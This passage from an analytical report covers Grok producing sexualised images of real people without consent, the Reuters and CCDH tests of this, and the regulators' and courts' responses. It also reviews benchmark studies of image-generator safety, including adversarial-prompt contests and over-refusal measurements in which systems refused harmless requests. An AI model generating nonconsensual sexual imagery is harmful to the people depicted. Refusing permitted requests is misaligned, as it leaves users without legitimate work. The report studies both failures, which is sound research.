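With a sample this large, chance could shift the 65 percent by less than one percentage point either way. The figure depends much more on how CCDH defined "sexualised". It counted any picture that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH cautioned that it hadn't looked at the original photographs or prompts, or established whether anyone had consented (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). The 3 million must therefore include some pictures like Musk's, which people made of themselves as a joke.

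The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of children in its sample, and each sampled picture represents about 231 others, which gives an estimate of about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is appalling. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the evidence because CCDH's definition was broader than the usual legal ones and its figure isn't a minimum.

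X was also slow to remove the pictures. On 15 January, 29 percent of the pictures of children in the sample were still accessible on X, and some that X had removed from posts still opened through their direct URLs (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

### Paying users first, then a wider block

X's first change, on 8 or 9 January, was to limit Grok's image feature on the network to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that the number of pictures fell significantly, but subscribers could still get the same kinds of pictures of strangers. The arrangement also looked worse because everyone who still had the feature was now paying the company.

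On 14 January X announced that it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and promised further restrictions in places where such content is illegal. The same day Musk posted a rule for users who had switched on adult content, allowing "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films (reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

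In the week after the wider block, Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Times found that the block didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could keep making sexual pictures in private.

Some coverage made the announcement sound broader than it was. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) described measures to stop Grok from undressing images of real people. Britain's communications regulator called the changes "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. X had mainly promised to clean up the public account, and it mostly did, but this did not help a woman whose colleague altered her photograph in the app.

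### Reuters' test of the chatbot

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and Britain, tested how much had changed for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Everyone pictured was taking part in the test, but the reporters told Grok that they were friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't agreed to the images. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts.

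LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, which carries the agency's report in full, gives the results. In the first round, from 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. Grok made more pictures of one man after a reporter told it that he had seen the earlier ones and was crying.

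The success rate fell from 82 percent to 67 percent, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed something. The numbers don't settle it. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. They are informative about a different question, though. A result of 29 out of 43 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 53 to 80 percent for prompts like these, and even the lower figure means that Grok complied more often than not, two weeks after X announced the wider block. (The real range is somewhat wider, because some prompts followed others in the same conversation.)

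ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or near-identical prompt that Reuters gave them. Reuters doesn't say how many each received. If one of them received all 43, its true rate of complying with such prompts is probably below 7 percent, and the difference from Grok can't plausibly be luck. The refusals also show that a chatbot could refuse such requests in January 2026 without any technical breakthrough.

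The test can't show how often Grok complied with real abusers, because most of them presumably don't say that the person in the photograph hasn't consented. Reuters did say so in its prompts, which made the violation unusually easy for a prompt filter to detect. Grok declined 24 of the 98 prompts in the two rounds but explained that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. In the others, it gave no answer, a generic error or pictures of different, apparently AI-generated people. Some of these responses may have been ordinary faults rather than refusals.

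Later evidence is patchier. A June headline, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), concerns a failure to remove existing pictures and doesn't show that Grok was still making them. Mindgard got new pictures from Grok that summer, but they were of invented people. Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results shortly before it sued in November.

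### Regulators and courts

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, mainly covers services on which users share content with one another. On 3 February Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* explained that the case wouldn't address the use of Grok to create the pictures, because the relevant offence wasn't yet in force or on the Act's list of priority offences. Ofcom was therefore investigating the public network, which X had largely cleaned up, and not the private chatbot, which had just failed Reuters' test.

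On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this at once. This fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had made no findings against X by then and promised another update before the end of the year.

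The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, which still had no outcome when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. X had filed three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok. One discussed child sexual abuse material and classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who has studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week she wrote, but she doubts that Europe needs more rules if it doesn't enforce the ones it has.

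In the US, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and on the 16th ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit pictures of people without their consent. In March, Baltimore sued under its consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026)). A group of women also brought a proposed class action in California, and a judge let them remain anonymous. In September, the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action, from August, alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive pictures that Grok generated (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*), but no court has ruled on that allegation.

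Virginia and Oregon filed the first lawsuits by US states on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that SpaceX had warned investors in October that Virginia might sue. Both states rely on consumer protection law and argue that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. According to Popular AI, a court could impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and up to $25,000 in Oregon.

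The two attorneys general can use xAI's written policy to support their argument that it misled people. Companies usually cite such rules to show that they forbid abuse, but the rules can also be evidence of what the companies promised and didn't deliver. A company that promised nothing would be safer from this claim, though not from Oregon's second one.

### Users' responsibility and free speech

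X placed the responsibility on users from the start. In early January, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). When the two states sued, X's safety team said the company prohibited sexual content involving minors and explicit pictures of real people without their consent, and blamed users for deliberately getting around the safeguards.

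xAI says it has acted on this. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) gives the company's figures for 2026 on users who made child-exploitation pictures, with 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for such cases, leading to at least 244 arrests. This is serious work, and people who use Grok to abuse children deserve most of the blame for it. But a suspension comes after the picture exists, and the figures don't cover pictures of adults.

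The claim that users got around the safeguards doesn't fit the evidence, except perhaps for the most extreme pictures, which Reuters didn't request. Reuters' reporters told Grok plainly what they wanted and that the person objected, and Weatherbed pressed a button that xAI had provided. Grok made these pictures itself, and on X it also published them, so the argument that users are responsible is less convincing than it would be for photo-editing software. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

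Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. If that's right, it would help explain why even simple checks were missing. xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions about Grok and repeatedly sent a standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

The company's objection to censorship is stronger when it concerns the breadth of particular laws. On 1 August 2026 Minnesota banned apps and websites that let people make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, with fines of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access or download. A business whose users made 100,000 unlawful pictures could owe up to $50 billion. xAI had sued in July, arguing that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. It said the law could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, such as an AI picture of the politicians J.B. Pritzker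 and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

The sumo picture shows two real men nearly naked without their consent, but it's also ordinary political satire of a kind newspapers have printed for centuries. A law or filter based only on how much skin a real person shows would treat it like the altered photographs of women on X. X's own rule of 14 January has the same problem because it bars Grok's account from putting any real person in revealing clothing.

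But most of the winter's pictures seem to have been very different from that example. A legislature could protect satire of politicians and still forbid an app from digitally undressing someone's classmate, though it is unclear whether Minnesota's law draws that line well enough. Judge Donovan Frank twice declined to suspend the law, most recently on 4 September, because xAI hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case continued. He added that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State".

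## What tests of ordinary and hostile prompts have measured

Reuters tested Grok with 98 prompts. Researchers and AI companies have run much larger tests of how often image generators produce forbidden pictures and how often they refuse harmless requests. The rate of forbidden pictures ranges from under 1 percent to almost 90 percent, depending mainly on who chose the prompts and whether any filters were running.

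### Prompts from real users

For *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica, a public archive of prompts and their pictures, for 26 words and phrases about subjects such as violence, sex, self-harm and hate. For each search term, they took the prompts behind up to 250 of the best-matching pictures. Lexica compared the terms with the pictures, so a prompt could be included without containing any of them.

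A tool that scores text for toxicity flagged only 1.5 percent of the prompts. Yet when the researchers used Stable Diffusion without a safety filter to make ten pictures from each prompt, two classifiers judged 39 percent of the pictures inappropriate. The share ranged from 34 percent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 percent for shocking images.

One of the classifiers often flagged harmless pictures, and the researchers put the rate of such false alarms at roughly 9 percent. If the classifiers missed nothing, the true share t satisfies

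0.39 = t + 0.09 × (1 − t)

which gives about 33 percent. That is still high, but it isn't the rate for ordinary users. The researchers had chosen prompts whose earlier pictures resembled something unpleasant, so new pictures from the same prompts were likely to be unpleasant too. The test is better evidence about prompt filters, because one that looked only for toxic wording would have stopped very few of these requests.

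In a second experiment, Schramowski and colleagues used a neutral two-word prompt, changing only the nationality, and made 100 pictures for each of 50 countries. On average, 35 percent showed explicit nudity, but for Japan over 75 percent did. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 training pictures closest to the Japanese version of the prompt, 90 were explicit, compared with an average of 22 across the 50 countries.

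The researchers also proposed a remedy, which extends the guidance formula that Stable Diffusion already used:

ε̂ = ε(x) + s × [ε(x, p) − ε(x) − γ]

The new term γ points towards a list of unwanted things, including hate, nudity and blood, so subtracting it steers the picture away from them. It is zero in the parts of the picture that aren't moving towards anything on the list, so more of the picture stays intact than with an ordinary negative prompt. At a medium setting the method might put a naked figure in a bikini, and at stronger settings in something more like a dress. The strongest setting reduced the share of pictures flagged as inappropriate from 39 to 9 percent, which is about the false-alarm rate. A negative prompt with the same list reduced it to 18 percent.

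This method works only if the generator can depict nudity and blood, so Schramowski and colleagues advised against removing all such pictures from the training data. Two of them later helped Friedrich and colleagues test such filtering. After filtering, 13.6 percent of results were unsafe. Using a text encoder (the part of a generator that converts the prompt into numbers) trained for safety lowered that share to 9.6 percent.

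### What volunteers found and filters missed

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. In the first round, from July to October 2023, volunteers saw up to 12 pictures for each prompt they typed. The pictures came from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and volunteers did not know which generator had made each one. They could submit any harmful picture with an explanation of what was wrong with it. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-picture pairs.

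Five trained raters then checked each pair. A volunteer earned points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. Quaye and colleagues counted a prompt or picture as unsafe in the human ratings unless at least three raters called it safe. They also ran the pairs through a set of commercial safety classifiers.

The text classifiers passed 69 percent of the prompts that people had rated unsafe. They did especially badly when a prompt used coded language or described harmless things that look like forbidden ones, though people could recognise the intention from context. The image classifiers passed 14 percent of the pictures that people had rated unsafe.

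For 657 submissions, people and text classifiers agreed that the prompt was safe, yet people rated 64 percent of the resulting pictures unsafe. Only an output filter could have stopped those pictures. For about half of the submissions, the volunteers reported using no particular method of attack.

The raters also disagreed with the volunteers. Volunteers reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pictures, but a majority of raters saw it in only three. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they regard as a stereotype. Agreement was closer on sexually explicit pictures, with 821 reported by volunteers and 769 confirmed by a majority of raters. An output filter for nudity can therefore have a clearer target than one for offensive stereotypes, which has to follow somebody's opinion.

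The contest can't show how often innocent prompts go wrong, because volunteers kept trying prompts until one went wrong and submitted only the failures. One volunteer tried more than 7,000 prompts.

### Successors in 2026

Some volunteers in the Nibbler contest got gore after specifying that they didn't want any. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) tested eight systems for this kind of fault, using prompts that mention something without asking to see it, for instance because it is absent or someone is only thinking about it. In the worst of four groups of prompts, which involved perspective, the unwanted thing appeared in 68 percent of pictures after correction for the automatic judge's errors. Such prompts make up about 2 percent of current collections, so a general test could easily miss the problem.

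Other recent tests use openly hostile prompts. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five open models, some of which users had modified to remove restrictions, with unsafe prompts generated automatically from news captions. People judged 1,500 of the pictures and found harmful content in 89.2 percent of the results for gore, 47.6 percent for sexual content and 43.6 percent for stereotypes. These figures mostly describe what generators draw when they have few restrictions.

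Commercial products with safeguards can also do badly. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes two image generators among its seven models. On one safety benchmark, it found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52 percent of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40 percent of the time. Both had particular trouble with violent and disturbing content. Nano Banana Pro tended to turn a hostile prompt into a milder picture, whereas Seedream either blocked the request or let it through, sometimes producing very nasty pictures.

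### Refusing harmless requests

A generator could pass all of these tests by refusing everything. *OVERT* checks for this by pairing nearly every harmless prompt in a smaller set of 1,800 with a harmful counterpart. A language model wrote the prompts, and people checked samples of them. The researchers counted how often five systems refused each kind of prompt. They also had three AI models judge the pictures, because a system can respond safely to a harmful prompt by drawing something harmless.

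| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe response to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The researchers describe a trade-off between safety and usefulness, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). But the developers' version of DALL·E 3 responded safely to more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro while refusing fewer harmless ones, so better filters can evidently improve both safety and usefulness at once.

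Refusal rates also depend on the kind of filter. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on checking the finished picture, refused 97 percent of the harmful prompts about violence but also 86.5 percent of the harmless ones. It refused only 10 percent of harmful prompts about individuals' privacy, presumably because a picture of a medical record needn't look alarming. For illegal activities, two systems refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. In one case, they refused a video game scene about drug smuggling but accepted the matching realistic prompt.

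Rewriting the harmless prompts reduced refusals, sometimes sharply. Of those about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 percent before rewriting and 3 percent after. But only 44 percent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so the picture would often have shown something other than what the user asked for.

These refusal rates don't apply to everyday requests either, because the researchers kept harmless prompts that another model tended to refuse. Almost all of them therefore contain something an oversensitive filter might react to.

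*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) measured the stereotypes that image generators default to, and also found needless refusals. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2 percent of requests, including 44 percent of those about race. It failed on all three attempts to illustrate a neutral prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3 percent of requests. Missing pictures also affect the stereotype results, because a generator that refuses the difficult prompts is scored only on the rest.

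### OpenAI's scores in March 2025

OpenAI measured both kinds of error for the image generator built into GPT-4o. The "not unsafe" score is the share of cases in which the system produced nothing that broke the company's rules. The "not over-refused" score is the share in which it didn't refuse a permitted request. OpenAI first ran the prompt and output filters alone, then added the chat model's own refusals.

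| Source of prompts | Not unsafe: filters only | Not unsafe: with chat refusals | Not over-refused: filters only | Not over-refused: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automatically written | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals reduced violations from 4.5 to 2.9 percent and raised over-refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 percent. If both scores cover the same conversations, the refusals prevented 16 violations and blocked 85 permitted requests per 1,000 conversations, or about five blocked requests for each violation prevented. On the realistic prompts, they prevented three violations and blocked three permitted requests per 1,000. They blocked fewer permitted requests there because fewer of those requests come close to breaking a rule.

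Violent, abusive and hateful pictures caused the most difficulty. With chat refusals on, 4.8 percent of the outside testers' cases in this category still ended in a violation. The system also over-refused in 20.5 percent, which a horror illustrator would have noticed more than the violations.

The realistic prompts produced more violations than the hostile ones, at a rate of 6.8 percent with every safeguard running. The rate for everyday requests was probably lower, because OpenAI took these prompts from across its safety categories and everyday requests were presumably rare among them. However, the company also described the set as representative of actual use.

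Some results from small test sets are also hard to interpret. For instructions about illegal activities, OpenAI reports a "not unsafe" score of 0.999 from 25 human-written examples. One failure in 25 would give 0.96 and no failures would give 1, so the score can't be a simple pass rate. It may be an average of an automatic grader's ratings.

### Two percentages for the same 27 pictures

In April 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. A model graded each result ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI also tested the thinking mode and ran the same prompts more than once because the first run produced so few violations.

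| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating pictures caught | 658 | 406 |
| Violating pictures missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of violating pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In ordinary mode, the safeguards missed 27 of 685 violating pictures, or 3.9 percent. Those 27 were also 0.9 percent of all 3,112 pictures. The second figure is smaller because more than three-quarters of the pictures broke no rule in the first place:

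27/3,112 = (685/3,112) × (27/685) ≈ 0.220 × 0.039 ≈ 0.009

The 3.9 percent measures the filters, and the 0.9 percent measures the whole system when someone sends it prompts like these. OpenAI emphasises that 99.1 percent of the results were safe. That is accurate, but it includes pictures the filters never needed to stop, which makes the filters look more effective than they are.

Thinking mode turns many hostile requests into harmless pictures, so it made far fewer violating pictures than ordinary mode. But the safeguards missed 12.5 percent of the violating pictures it did make, more than three times the share they missed in ordinary mode. This is most likely because thinking mode had already prevented the obvious violations, leaving ones that were harder for both it and the filters to detect. The two differences nearly cancel out, so a hostile prompt was about equally likely to succeed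 in either mode.

In ordinary mode, the check on pictures caught 598 violations and the check on prompts caught 529, including 60 that the first had missed. If the two checks made mistakes independently, they would both have missed about

685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

pictures. The actual number was 27, so they shared some blind spots, but not many. The grader may have blind spots too. If it failed to recognise a violation, the picture would count as safe whether or not the filters had caught it.

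OpenAI published no over-refusal scores in this card or the one for Images 2.5. A system that blocked every request would have scored 100 percent for safe output in April, so the cards can't show whether the safeguards became more accurate or just stricter.

### Images 2.5 by category

In September 2026, OpenAI tested two versions of its next generator, called Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. OpenAI gives the share of hostile prompts that ended with a forbidden picture the user would have seen:

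| Category | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

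Most of the figures improved, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences was statistically significant. Its test considers only the prompts on which the two generators had different outcomes. Even if all of those prompts favour the same generator, there must be at least six for the result to reach the usual 5 percent level. The extremism set may have had as few as 39 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.56 percent to zero represents a single picture.

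Overall, both new versions produced harmless pictures significantly more often than Images 2.0 did, which left the filters with less to block. Reliance on the filters also varied widely by category. Sunburst made a harmless picture for only 10.4 percent of the sexual prompts, and the safeguards blocked almost everything else. If every blocked picture broke a rule, the safeguards caught more than 99 percent of the forbidden sexual pictures but only about 78 percent of the forbidden pictures about wrongdoing, possibly because nudity is usually easy to see and a diagram that helps someone commit a crime may look like any other diagram.

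Images 2.0 failed on 1.64 percent of the prompts in this test, up from 0.9 percent in April. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, which could come from different prompts, safeguards or grading. Images 2.5 did better than Images 2.0 when OpenAI tested the two together, but it would look worse if its September score were compared with Images 2.0's April score.

OpenAI announced another generator on 4 November in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The generator has a separate system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so the September results no longer describe the company's newest product.

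### What the tests leave out

OpenAI published the April results a few weeks before people began asking ChatGPT to restore photographs they hadn't attached. The results don't contradict what happened later, because OpenAI had written its test prompts to break existing rules in categories it already tracked, and a polite request about a missing photograph fits none of those categories.

More prompts of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because someone has to think of a use before writing a prompt for it, and the grader compares the picture with the existing policy. *FVH-Bench* (2026) is meant to test safety beyond overtly harmful pictures, but like any fixed benchmark, it depends on what its designers thought of.

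Testers could look for unforeseen failures by giving generators incomplete or contradictory requests, such as ones with missing files, blank pictures or instructions that make no sense. They could also take a random sample of ordinary requests and ask people whether each picture was a reasonable response. OpenAI warns that its hostile prompts don't reflect ordinary traffic, and has published no comparable rate for ordinary requests.

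That rate matters because of the number of pictures involved. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported in September that people were creating more than 3 billion pictures a week with its products. By November the figure was 4 billion. The following illustration uses the September figure and otherwise mostly invented numbers. Let h be the share of requests that are hostile, m the share of those that produce a forbidden picture, and a the share of ordinary requests that produce one by accident. The overall rate is then

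h × m + (1 − h) × a

If one request in 1,000 were hostile and m were 0.9 percent, as in the April test, hostile users would get about 27,000 forbidden pictures a week. If one ordinary request in 100,000 also produced a forbidden picture, ordinary users would get about 30,000 more. If that rate were one in a million, they would get about 3,000. The April test can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures only m.

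A test of ordinary requests would have to be large to show that failures are rare. If n randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. Even if 3,112 ordinary requests produced no failures, there could still be almost 3 million accidental pictures a week. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 pictures without a failure, roughly the number OpenAI's users were making every minute in September.
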